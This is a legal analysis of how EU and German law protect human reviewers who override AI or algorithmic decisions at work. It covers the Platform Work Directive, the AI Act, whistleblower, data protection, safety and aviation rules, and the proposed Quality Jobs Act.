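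The Directive is harder to apply when the platform outsources the review. If the reviewer works for a service company and the platform asks that company to send somebody else, the reviewer keeps their job but loses the assignment, and perhaps a bonus. Article 10(2) prohibits adverse treatment without specifying by whom, so it can be read as covering both companies. Article 3 guarantees equal protection to people who work through intermediaries, but only if they do the platform work, so it doesn't help the reviewer.

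The protection also depends on where the reviewer works, because employees normally rely on the employment law of that country. A reviewer in Kraków who checks the accounts of couriers in Lisbon would therefore depend mainly on how Poland implements the clause, and a reviewer outside the EU would probably have no protection under it.

### Whether the clause protects a mistaken override

The clause dates from the Commission's proposal of December 2021, which is available in the Council of the EU's public register. The protection has since become broader.

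| Version | Authority | Acts protected |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Authority to monitor the system's impact | "overriding automated decisions or suggestions for decisions" |
| Parliament, 2022 | Adds intervening on decisions and reverting them | Same as the Commission |
| Council, June 2023 | Adds overriding automated decisions | "exercising their functions" |
| Final directive, 2024 | Same as the Council | "where they exercise their functions" |

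The 2021 wording protected reviewers only when they overrode the software. The final wording also covers a reviewer who reports that the software flags migrants more often, or who concludes in an evaluation that the platform should switch it off. The final wording no longer mentions "suggestions", but this should make little difference, because reviewers oversee decisions that a system supports as well as those it takes, and that job includes rejecting recommendations.

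The protection covers adverse treatment only if it is a response to the reviewer's oversight work, because the wording in the directive's preamble, as officially published by the European Union, is "for exercising their functions". The alternative wording, "where they exercise their functions", could be read literally to mean that a platform may never discipline a working reviewer, even for theft.

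None of the versions requires the override to be correct. Suppose the reviewer rejects 200 recommended suspensions in three months, and 15 of those couriers turn out to have committed fraud. If the clause protected only the other 185 overrides, the reviewer could not tell in advance which overrides were safe, and would have reason to avoid all the doubtful ones. An honest mistake is also part of exercising the function, so the clause very likely protects it.

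The Directive has no explicit exception for bad faith or incompetence, but the protection must have limits. A reviewer who clears a courier in return for money is abusing the function rather than exercising it. Incompetence is more difficult, but Article 10(2) requires the platform to use competent people, so it can hardly prevent the platform from retraining or replacing a reviewer who decides badly over hundreds of cases, as long as the platform judges wrongly confirmed suspensions by the same standard as wrong overrides.

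Under the final wording, reviewers can also invoke the protection when they have wrongly followed the software. This is fairer than the 2021 version and removes the career reason to prefer either following the software or overriding it, but overriding still takes more effort.

### What it adds to the AI Act

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires competence, training, authority and "support". The directive omits "support" but explicitly mentions overriding, requires enough staff and prohibits adverse treatment. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)762* (2021), a copy of the Commission's reasons for its proposal, says the new rights "build on and extend" the oversight duties then planned for the AI Act. The Commission therefore seems to have regarded protection from dismissal as an addition to those duties, which is another argument against reading it into the word "authority".

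The AI Act has one advantage over the Platform Work Directive. As a regulation, it will bind employers directly once its duties apply, whereas a reviewer cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes national law.

### Enough staff and a duty to fix the system

Article 10(2) also requires "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight, because a protected reviewer with 1,000 cases a day would achieve little. It sets no ratio of reviewers to couriers. A report by the Commission's expert group on the directive, cited by Wray, describes the oversight model as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that people monitor the system and intervene where necessary but do not approve every decision.

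Humans could not feasibly review every one of the most common decisions. If 10,000 couriers each receive 20 delivery offers a day, the software makes 200,000 allocation decisions. Checking just one in 1,000, at five minutes each, would take almost 17 hours, or more than two full-time reviewers. But a human has to make every decision to suspend an account, so a platform that wants to block a stolen account at three in the morning needs somebody on duty.

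At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual decisions affect the people who work through it, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results. The European Parliament had wanted annual evaluations. According to Wray, the expert group suggests using a representative sample of decisions.

If the oversight or evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed somebody's rights, Article 10(3) requires the platform to take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including changing the system or ending its use "if appropriate". Parliament's version would have required platforms to stop using a system immediately if they could neither avoid nor mitigate a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The final text sets no deadline. Even so, a reviewer's finding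 can force a platform to rebuild software it depends on, which gives it a much stronger motive to retaliate than having to reinstate one courier would.

The deadlines for individual complaints put reviewers under time pressure. A platform must reply within two weeks of a courier's request for review, but it must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", which Wray takes to mean the original decision. If the platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but any correction is due by 15 March. Platforms can meet both deadlines only by reviewing complaints faster than the reply deadline requires.

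### A burden of proof that helps couriers but not reviewers

Article 10(2) doesn't specify how a reviewer can prove that an override was the reason for adverse treatment. The directive's detailed rules on retaliation, in Articles 22 and 23, protect "persons performing platform work".

Article 23 would be very useful to a reviewer. It prohibits dismissing people, or preparing to dismiss them, for exercising their rights under the directive. People who suspect this has happened can demand written reasons. If they then show a court facts that suggest retaliation, the platform has to prove that it acted on other grounds. Member states need not shift the burden of proof in this way in proceedings where the court itself investigates the facts.

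Suppose the platform dismisses the reviewer for "low productivity" three weeks after they rejected 40 suspensions in one batch. The reviewer has a good appraisal from the previous year and a manager's email complaining about the batch. If Article 23 applied, this evidence would probably be enough to make the platform prove that productivity was the real reason. A courier dismissed in similar circumstances for filing a complaint could rely on that article, but the reviewer has to rely on ordinary national law, which may require them to prove the platform's motive.

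A reviewer could try to argue that they perform platform work too. The directive defines it as work "organised through a digital labour platform" under a contract with the platform or an intermediary, and doesn't expressly exclude office staff. But the definition also refers to the recipient of a service, such as the customer who orders a meal. If it covered everyone on the payroll, the platform's accountants would be platform workers, which legislators can hardly have intended. The argument is stronger for a reviewer who checks flagged accounts as small paid tasks through an app. Wray points out that a business can count as a platform even when people do such tasks for the company itself.

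The same limit applies to Article 18, which guarantees access to dispute resolution and adequate compensation. The mismatch was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so it wasn't a concession made during the negotiations. It may be an oversight by the drafters, who put the protection for reviewers in the chapter on algorithms but wrote the remedies chapter to cover couriers and drivers.

How much this matters depends on the country and the type of penalty. An employee with a permanent contract loses little where employers have to justify every dismissal anyway. The gap is more serious for freelancers, people on probation, and reviewers who receive a poor appraisal or worse shifts. Couriers also get less help in challenging milder penalties, because the burden of proof shifts for dismissal and equivalent measures, not for all the adverse treatment that Article 22 covers.

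Article 21 of the directive lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence in any proceedings "concerning the provisions of this Directive". The 2021 proposal had limited this to disputes about employment status. A reviewer who sues under a national law implementing Article 10(2) could therefore ask for the whole team's override logs and appraisals, which would show whether people who overrode more often received lower ratings.

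Article 19 allows representatives of couriers and drivers to take part in proceedings to enforce any of the directive's obligations. A drivers' union could arguably use it to challenge a rule that punishes reviewers for overrides, since drivers suffer when reviewers are afraid to help them. The union would not have to wait for a reviewer to risk a lawsuit. Member states could also protect reviewers by extending Article 23's burden of proof to them.

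### Which authority can fine the platform

The maximum fine for breaching Articles 7 to 11 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for serious breaches of the GDPR. A platform with a turnover of €2 billion could in theory pay €80 million.

That maximum probably wouldn't often apply to the treatment of a reviewer. Data protection authorities enforce these articles only "as far as data-protection matters are concerned", and removing someone from a team looks like an employment matter. An authority could argue that frightened reviewers can't safeguard couriers' data, but a platform would contest this. Wray expects labour inspectorates or similar bodies to handle whatever falls outside data protection.

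For those matters, each member state sets its own penalties, which must be effective, dissuasive and proportionate to factors including the number of workers affected. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) records that the member states' negotiators rejected Parliament's call for compulsory financial penalties that rose with that number. A state that counts only the punished reviewer as affected might set a low fine, even if the punishment discourages a team that decides on thousands of accounts.

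### Four countries at the deadline

Four countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 to implement the directive, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, a report for the news site EUobserver. Human Rights Watch (2026) had counted three in late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth is Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft at that point. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans by the deadline, according to 444.

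These tallies record only whether a country has adopted a law, not how the law words the protection for reviewers. Public debate has mostly been about whether couriers and drivers are employees. Wray, for example, describes an employers' proposal in Poland that would have made it much harder to presume an employment relationship. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), but that status doesn't protect the person who reviews a courier's suspension.

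A national law that only copied Article 10(2) would not settle whether contact persons and outsourced staff are protected, who must prove the reason for a reviewer's dismissal, or what compensation the reviewer is due. A better law would name these groups, apply the same burden-of-proof rule to them as to couriers, and list poor appraisals and lost bonuses as examples of adverse treatment.

In countries that have missed the deadline, a reviewer at a private platform can't sue under the directive alone. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, which may help where a general rule against unfair dismissal leaves room for interpretation. This helps much less where national law has no rule that a court could apply to a lost bonus or a cancelled freelance contract.

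The Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that miss the deadline. These start with a formal letter and can end with fines from the Court of Justice. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay with the EU's whistleblower directive. It suspects that some governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the new rules, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them.

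The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029 and propose amendments where appropriate. It must pay particular attention to intermediaries and to the presumption of employment. The protection of reviewers is not among the listed priorities.

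## Which other protections a reviewer can use

Outside platform work, reviewers whose employers punish them for overriding AI recommendations have to rely on laws that mainly protect other people, such as whistleblowers, data protection officers and safety staff.

Suppose a recruiter at a German bank with 300 employees reviewed 60 shortlists from an AI ranking tool in 2026 and rejected 18, while colleagues with similar workloads rejected about three each. Five of the rejected shortlists left out women with career breaks for parental leave, and the other 13 left out candidates with relevant experience. In December the bank lowered the recruiter's appraisal from "good" to "needs improvement", citing slow work and weak judgement but not the overrides, and the recruiter lost a €2,000 bonus as a result. Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive would prohibit this if the overrides were the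 real reason, but it doesn't apply to the bank, which is not a platform.

### Protection for people who report breaches

The Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. It covers employees, freelancers, job applicants, former staff and people who work for contractors, so an outsourced reviewer could use it too. It also protects colleagues who might suffer because of their connection with the reporter.

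Article 19 prohibits every form of retaliation. Its examples include a withheld promotion, a transfer of duties, the failure to renew a temporary contract and a negative performance assessment like the one the bank recruiter received.

The rule on proof is even more useful, because the recruiter only has to show that they made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the bank must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Unlike a courier who sues under the Platform Work Directive, the recruiter doesn't first need facts that suggest retaliation, such as an incriminating email. National law must also provide full compensation and, where appropriate, interim relief during the case.

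To be protected, reporters need to have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it, but they don't have to be right. Koivula and Koch stress in their guide to whistleblowing under the AI Act that protection does not depend on whether an investigation confirms a violation.

### Why an override is usually not a report

The directive defines a report as an oral or written communication of information on breaches. When the recruiter rejects a shortlist and writes "strong candidates missing", they tell the bank that they disagree with the software. This is not a report of a breach, because a poor shortlist is not in itself illegal.

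A comment such as "nobody reads the CVs the tool rejects, and I think that's unlawful" would contain information on a possible breach. But Article 6 protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the channels and procedures that the directive prescribes. A comment box in recruitment software or an email to a supervisor may not count. A recruiter who follows only the company's own escalation procedure could therefore lack this protection.

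The safer course is to send the same information through the official channel. Private employers with 50 or more workers must have one, as must companies of any size covered by the EU's listed financial services laws, which should include most small banks. The bank must acknowledge the report within seven days, have an impartial person follow it up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The recruiter may also go straight to the responsible authority.

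Even a proper report would not protect the recruiter from being punished for the overrides. Suppose the recruiter had reported in October that nobody reads the rejected CVs. The court would presume that the December appraisal was retaliation, but the bank might produce the override log and argue that it marked the recruiter down for rejecting 18 shortlists, not for the report. This could be the bank's best defence, since the directive doesn't protect overrides. The court might not accept it, because the bank would still have to explain why 18 overrides justified a poor rating, which would be difficult if most of them were correct.

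### What the recruiter can report before December 2027

*Article 87*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page on that provision, shows that the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission clarified that this protection would not apply automatically until 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment did not change that date. Its preamble explains that it postponed only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems.

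Those sections contain Articles 14 and 26. Protection for reporting breaches of the Act therefore started 16 months before the oversight duties that reviewers are most likely to report on. Until those duties apply, the bank can't breach Article 26 by giving its recruiters too little authority.

The recruiter can already report breaches of other duties in the Act. For example, they could report a bank that used emotion recognition in video interviews or took no measures to support its recruiters' AI literacy. They could also report a chatbot that didn't tell applicants they were dealing with an AI, since The Legal 500 notes that the transparency duties have applied since August 2026. These breaches have little to do with a recruiter's power to reject a shortlist.

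The Whistleblower Directive also covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur". If the bank announced in October 2027 that a new ranking tool would go live in January 2028 and that recruiters must accept its shortlists, the recruiter could plausibly report a breach before it happened. The argument is much weaker for the tool the bank already uses, because the exception for older systems may keep that tool outside the Act for years. A recruiter who didn't know about this exception might still have reasonable grounds for a report, but a compliance officer would find it hard to argue that they did.

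Data protection law offers a better route today. Koivula and Koch point out that the directive already covered privacy and data protection before August 2026. If the recruiter's colleagues approve shortlists without opening any CVs, applicants left off them may be rejected without anyone considering the decision, a possible breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. The bank may reply that a human formally makes each decision, but the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, which fairly describes a token review.

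The recruiter could include the December appraisal in this report as evidence that the bank discourages real reviews. The presumption of retaliation would then apply to any later punishment, but not to the appraisal, which came before the report. Giving the same evidence to a rejected applicant would be riskier. The directive protects reports through internal and official channels and, under strict conditions, public disclosure, but it does not ordinarily protect someone who privately gives evidence to a person who wants to sue.

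Once Article 26 covers the bank's tool, the recruiter could report that punishing overrides deprives reviewers of the "authority" the article requires. The dispute over what that word means could help the recruiter. Even if a court later decided that it means only formal powers, the report would probably still be protected, because the wider reading is reasonable.

How well this works depends on the national laws that implement the directive. Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. They cite a 2024 report in which the Commission found weaknesses in several countries' protection against retaliation. The Commission's AI Office also accepts reports through an online tool. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the tool covers breaches of the high-risk rules, but a national authority will normally be responsible for a bank's recruitment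 software. According to eucrim, the AI Office tells whistleblowers within 14 working days whether it can handle their case.

### Data protection officers

The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on data protection and monitors whether the organisation complies. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to perform their tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

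This rule protects data protection officers for doing their job, even if they haven't made a report or faced an emergency. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted it broadly in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). LH was both head of legal affairs and data protection officer at a German company, which gave her notice in July 2018 because it was outsourcing both functions. The court said the rule covers any decision that ends an officer's duties, puts them at a disadvantage or penalises them, if the reason relates to the officer's tasks. It applies to both employees and outside contractors. A bank that gave its officer a poor appraisal for objecting to the ranking tool would very likely break the rule.

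German law went further and allowed the company to dismiss its officer only for just cause, even if the dismissal was unrelated to the officer's tasks. The lower courts had held that the reorganisation was not a just cause. The CJEU accepted this stricter rule, provided it doesn't prevent the dismissal of an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or fails to perform the tasks properly. Applying the same limit to a protected override right would address much of the worry that it would shelter incompetent reviewers.

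The bank could not protect its recruiters by making them all data protection officers. The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who also chaired the works council. The company removed him as officer at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority. The CJEU held that officers may not have other tasks in which they determine the objectives and methods of data processing, because they have to review these independently. It left the German court to decide whether chairing the works council was such a task. A recruiter who helps choose the criteria for a ranking tool would probably have this kind of conflict of interest.

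The bank recruiter can ask the data protection officer to look into the tool. If the officer then objects to it, Article 38(3) protects the officer but not the recruiter. The article also has no rule on who must prove why an employer imposed a penalty, so an officer given a poor appraisal after objecting would depend on national rules of evidence.

### Safety staff and workers in danger

*Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), the European Union's general directive on safety and health at work, contains an older form of this protection. Under Article 7, employers must designate one or more workers to help prevent occupational risks. They may not put these workers at any disadvantage for doing this work, and must give them adequate time for it. The workers must have the necessary capabilities and means, and there must be enough of them.

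Article 7 gives designated workers resources and protects them from punishment, while the AI Act's oversight articles do not explicitly do both. But Article 7 covers only work to prevent occupational risks. The bank could not lawfully punish a designated worker for warning that reviewing 150 applications a day was making recruiters ill. Article 7 would not protect a recruiter who rejected a shortlist because it overlooked good applicants, since that is unrelated to safety at work.

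Article 8 protects workers who act in an emergency. Paragraph 4 covers those who leave an area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Paragraph 5 is closer to an override. Workers must be able to take appropriate steps themselves if people face serious and imminent danger and the immediate superior cannot be reached. The employer may not disadvantage them for doing so "unless they acted carelessly or there was negligence on their part".

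A nurse who can't reach the doctor in charge might stop an infusion because the dose recommended by an AI system looks dangerous. Paragraph 5 mentions the safety of "other persons", which could include the patient, but the hospital could object that the directive is about workers' safety. The nurse's protection is therefore uncertain. If the nurse had misread the patient's weight, the exception for carelessness could remove that protection.

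That exception makes the paragraph a poor model for everyday overrides, because anyone who decides dozens of cases a day will sometimes misread a date or miss a line. The bank recruiter cannot use Article 8 anyway, because a bad shortlist puts nobody in imminent danger.

### Just culture in aviation

Aviation law gives more protection to staff who make mistakes. Regulation 376/2014, the European Union's law on reporting safety problems in civil aviation, defines a "just culture" as one in which organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

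The regulation requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and others to report significant safety risks within 72 hours, and lets people report lesser ones voluntarily. Employers may not treat employees or contracted staff unfavourably because of what a report says, whether they made the report or are mentioned in it. This rule also binds organisations that use contractors' services, so it closes the gap that outsourced reviewers may face under the Platform Work Directive.

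The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if the failure caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. A standard like this would protect the bank recruiter if they had overlooked one line in a CV, whereas the exception in Article 8(5) might not. Neither would protect a recruiter who rejected every shortlist without looking at it. Because the definition refers to experience and training, an employer that gave a reviewer only an hour's training would have to expect less of them.

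Companies must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on how they apply these principles. Each member state must also name a body to which staff can report violations, and employers may not penalise staff for reporting. Luxembourg has a dedicated body for this (Directorate of Civil Aviation, *Just Culture Body*). Such a body could be more useful than a right to sue for someone who can't afford a lawsuit over a poor appraisal.

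The binding rule is narrower than the definition. If an air traffic controller rejects an AI system's suggestion and then reports that two aircraft came too close, the employer may not punish the controller on the basis of that report. But if the employer already knew about the incident from the control room's logs, it could argue that it was relying on those instead. Recruitment software records every override, so the bank would hardly ever need the recruiter's own account. A version of the rule for reviewers would have to protect the reviewer's decision as well as the report about it.

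### Works council members

Under German law, an employer may not disadvantage works council members because of their work on the council, and it can generally dismiss them only for just cause, normally with the council's consent. The bank in the example, with 300 employees, would have a council of nine.

If the recruiter were one of the nine council members, the bank would find it very hard to dismiss them over the rejected shortlists, because the restriction on dismissal applies whatever the reason. To challenge the appraisal, though, they would have to show that the bank marked them down for their council work. That isn't what happened here, because rejecting shortlists is part of a recruiter's ordinary job, even if the recruiter also sits on the council.

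The works council can help the recruiter more through its say over appraisals. In Germany, an employer needs the council's consent to set general appraisal criteria or introduce software that can monitor employees' performance. If the bank had started counting overrides without asking the council, the recruiter would have a good argument against an appraisal based on that count. The recruiter can also complain about the appraisal, with a council member's support if they wish, and the bank may not disadvantage them for complaining.

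### German dismissal and equality law

Employees don't have to do anything special to be protected by ordinary dismissal law. Under Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act, people who have worked for more than six months in an establishment with more than ten employees can challenge a dismissal, and the employer must prove a sufficient reason connected with the employee's conduct or abilities, or with the needs of the business. A bank that dismissed the recruiter for weak judgement would normally have to show that the recruiter had performed substantially below expectations and had already been warned. Eighteen rejected shortlists would be poor evidence unless the bank could show that many of the rejections were mistakes.

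The Act doesn't cover appraisals and bonuses. The recruiter can add a written reply to their personnel file and, in some circumstances, ask a court to order the removal of an appraisal that rests on false facts. The German Civil Code also prohibits employers from disadvantaging employees for lawfully exercising their rights. It isn't clear that this covers overrides, because a recruiter who rejects a shortlist is arguably using a power of the job rather than a personal right. A contract or an agreement with the works council could settle this by calling the override a right. The recruiter would still generally have to prove the bank's motive.

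Equality law fits some of the overrides better. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act prohibits employers from punishing employees for refusing to follow a discriminatory instruction. If the bank had told its recruiters to accept the tool's shortlists, and the tool marked down women for taking parental leave, rejecting those shortlists would count as such a refusal. The recruiter would need evidence suggesting a link between the refusal and the appraisal, and the bank would then have to prove there was none.

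Equality law could apply only to the five shortlists that left out women with career breaks, because the other 13 were bad for a reason it doesn't address. Even for the five, the Act's wording protects employees who refuse an instruction that is actually discriminatory, so a recruiter who wrongly suspects bias may have a weaker case. The bank could also argue that it never gave an instruction, because recruiters were formally free to reject any shortlist.

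EU equality law also protects employees who support a victim of discrimination. In *Hakelbracht* (2019), a Belgian shop manager wanted to hire a pregnant applicant and objected when the company refused because of the pregnancy. The company later dismissed the manager. Belgian law protected supporters only if they had acted as witnesses and met certain formal requirements, and the CJEU ruled that this was too narrow. A recruiter who argues for an applicant against a discriminatory AI recommendation is in a similar position to the manager.

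### Which model fits overrides best

The table applies these laws to the bank recruiter's 18 overrides.

| Law | Who and what it protects | What it forbids | Who must prove the reason | The recruiter's overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Directive | People at work who report suspected breaches | Any retaliation | Employer, once there is a report and a detriment | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 38(3) | Data protection officers performing their tasks | Dismissal and other penalties | No special rule | Not covered |
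| Safety directive, Article 7(2) | Designated staff preventing occupational risks | Any disadvantage | No special rule | Not covered |
| Safety directive, Article 8(4) and (5) | Workers who leave or act in serious danger | Any disadvantage, with an exception for carelessness in Article 8(5) | No special rule | Not covered |
| Regulation 376/2014 | Aviation staff who report safety problems or appear in reports | Prejudice based on the report | No special rule | Not covered |
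| German works council law | Council members | Disadvantage for council work, dismissal without just cause | Mostly the employee for a disadvantage, the employer for a dismissal | Not covered |
| German dismissal law | Most employees after six months | Dismissal without sufficient reason | Employer | Covered only if the bank dismisses the recruiter |
| German equality law | Employees who refuse a discriminatory instruction | Any disadvantage | Employer, once evidence suggests a link | Five at most |

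Article 7(2) of the safety directive is probably the closest match, because it protects ordinary employees while they carry out an assigned task and entitles them to adequate time for it. The rule for data protection officers also protects a task, but it gives officers more independence than a reviewer needs. A bank with 20 recruiters can hardly let each of them report to the board and refuse all instructions on how to review applications.

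A version of Article 7(2) for AI reviewers would not protect someone who corrected a recommendation without having been assigned to oversight, and employers could keep the number of designated reviewers small. The article also doesn't specify what happens when a protected person makes a mistake. Aviation's standard handles mistakes better than the carelessness exception, because it allows for ordinary errors and still lets the employer act against reckless ones.

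The Whistleblower Directive's rule on proof would be hard to apply to overrides. Most people report a breach rarely, if ever, so a poor appraisal soon afterwards is suspicious, but reviewers may override recommendations every week. If an override followed by a disadvantage were enough for a presumption of retaliation, nearly every reviewer with a poor appraisal could claim it, including one who had done bad work. The rule in German equality law suits overrides better. Under it, the bank recruiter would have to show more than the overrides themselves, such as a rating that fell without any decline in the quality of their decisions, before the bank had to prove its reasons.

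## Proposals to extend protection to all workplaces

The simplest way to protect the bank recruiter would be to extend the Platform Work Directive's clause on reviewers to every employer. The European Parliament came close to asking for this on 17 December 2025, when it adopted a resolution on algorithmic management by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Unions want a binding law, while employers' organisations think existing laws are enough. The European Commission, which has to propose any new EU law, has promised a Quality Jobs Act that should cover the subject.

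### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament objects that the directive's rules on algorithmic management protect only people who work through platforms, although ordinary employers now widely use similar systems. It wants rules that cover every worker and employer in the EU. These would apply to automated systems that monitor workers or that make or support decisions about them, whether or not the systems use AI. They would include, for example, a supermarket's fixed-rule scheduling program, which neither the AI Act nor the directive covers.

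Under Parliament's proposal, humans would have to make all decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline. Employers would also have to consult workers' representatives before introducing or updating a system that directly affects pay, appraisals, tasks or working time. The proposal lists human oversight as a subject for these consultations, so a works council could ask how the company treats reviewers who disagree with the software.

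Reports differ on whether Parliament asked for binding legislation. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, says that Parliament called for a directive. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) reports that it left the legal form open. In the resolution, Parliament asks only for "a proposal" but names the treaty provisions on which the Commission should base it. One of them, Article 153(2)(b), lets the EU set minimum requirements for working conditions by directive. Parliament could instead have chosen point (a) of the same paragraph, which covers softer measures such as exchanges of good practice.

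Parliament therefore still voted to call for binding law, but it wants an impact assessment first, covering the effects on competitiveness and small companies. Its annex describes what the law should contain "if" the Commission then submits a proposal.

### Better protection for escalating than for overriding

Parliament recommends that the people responsible for oversight have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including the authority to override automated decisions". This wording closely follows Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive, but it omits the directive's requirement to provide enough staff and its protection of these people from dismissal and other adverse treatment.

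A separate recommendation would protect "workers exercising their rights" from adverse treatment, retaliation and dismissal. This wording fits an employee who asks for an explanation of a low performance score, but it is a poorer fit for a recruiter who shortlists a low-scoring applicant, because overriding an AI recommendation is arguably not a personal right. The same difficulty arises under the German Civil Code.

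Parliament also wants the new rules to give protection "at least equivalent" to existing EU law, including the Platform Work Directive. Drafters could take this as a reason to copy the directive's protection for reviewers. But the phrase comes from a recommendation on non-regression, so it may only mean that the new law must not weaken existing protections. On that reading, the Commission could follow every recommendation and still leave reviewers unprotected.

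Escalation would be safer under Parliament's proposal, which would let workers and their representatives request a review of how a system functions if they have a justified concern about bias, discrimination or faults. Under the AI Act, the company decides whether to investigate. The recruiter who found five women with low scores after parental leave could request a review, and an employer that punished the recruiter for it would be punishing a worker for exercising a right. The employer could still claim that it marked the recruiter down for the five overrides and not for the request, much as the bank could under whistleblower law.

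Even for workers who exercise a right, the resolution is vaguer than the directive. It recommends access to evidence in court, which could help a reviewer obtain override logs and appraisals, but doesn't mention shifting the burden of proof to the employer. It also refers to workers and employers, so freelance reviewers might not be covered.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission replied to Parliament on 10 March 2026. According to Agence Europe, the Commission repeated its commitment to respond to such resolutions with a legislative act, but wanted to wait for the results of its consultation of the social partners, the organisations representing employers and workers. It said it would concentrate on enforcing and clarifying the existing rules and, where necessary, consider "targeted complementary measures". A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak".

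The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas the act would cover: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. On algorithmic management, the Commission wants to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring.

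The aim of limiting monitoring may be the more useful one for reviewers. Software that counts a recruiter's overrides and feeds the total into an appraisal monitors the recruiter, so a strict limit on monitoring could stop the practice even if it didn't mention overrides. The limit would not cover a supervisor who notices, without such software, that a recruiter keeps disagreeing with the tool.

The first round of consultation, in December 2025 and January 2026, drew contributions from 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations at EU level. The second ran from 20 July to 28 September. Unions and employers could then have chosen to negotiate their own agreement, but their replies to the first round made this look unlikely. Agence Europe's *Quality jobs* reported that they disagreed on whether any new legislation was needed.

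It is also uncertain how much of the act will be binding. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complained in July that the Commission often listed non-legislative action among its options. Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) reports that in late August it was still open whether the Commission would propose one directive or several instruments. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who runs the joint Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears the political climate will weaken the reforms.

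Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped a proposal would be adopted in early December. None had appeared by 5 December. Even a prompt proposal would take years to take effect, because Parliament and the member states must agree on it before it is written into national law. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws, which most countries missed. At the same pace, the bank recruiter could expect protection in December 2031.

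### Human in control

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called for a directive to regulate AI at work, based on a "human in control" principle, in its October 2025 statement *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action*. It repeated the demand for binding legislation in its reply to the first consultation (ETUC, 2026).

Employers have already accepted a weaker form of the principle. In 2020, BusinessEurope, the largest European employers' federation, signed a framework agreement on digitalisation with ETUC that includes a chapter on keeping humans in control of AI. But the agreement relies on national employers' organisations and unions to put it into practice, so a recruiter could hardly use it to recover a lost bonus. ETUC's demand would make the principle enforceable in court.

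However, the phrase does not address the human's position. A company could claim that its recruiters are in control because they have the final say, and then rate them lower for using it. Unions that want to help reviewers need to ask for the half of Article 10(2) that Parliament left out.

Aloisi and De Stefano give one of the better arguments for extending protection to all workplaces. Employers may expect staff to produce more because AI supposedly makes them faster, even when the staff spend a lot of time checking unreliable output and correcting errors. People who review AI recommendations do this kind of work, and data protection law doesn't limit how much employers can expect them to produce. The two lawyers also cite a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater strain and exhaustion. Companies where jobs are already stressful may monitor more,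 so the association doesn't prove that monitoring is the cause.

They want the Quality Jobs Act to include a right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. Independence is the most relevant of these for reviewers, because a review probably cannot be independent if the employer is allowed to punish the reviewer.

### Whether existing law is enough

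Employers' organisations reply that the EU already has enough rules. BusinessEurope (2026) argues that good jobs result from competitiveness, and according to Pape, it also warns of harm from excessive regulation. The confederation of German employers (BDA) argues in its *Position paper on the European Commission’s proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that numerous EU and national rules already apply to AI and algorithmic management at work, and that more bureaucracy would hinder the use of these technologies.

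*Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a University of Oxford policy brief that draws on research led by the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, takes the opposite view. It finds that the rules that apply at work largely fail to address the harms of algorithmic management. One harm it identifies is that decisions may get worse if nobody in an organisation understands how its systems reach them.

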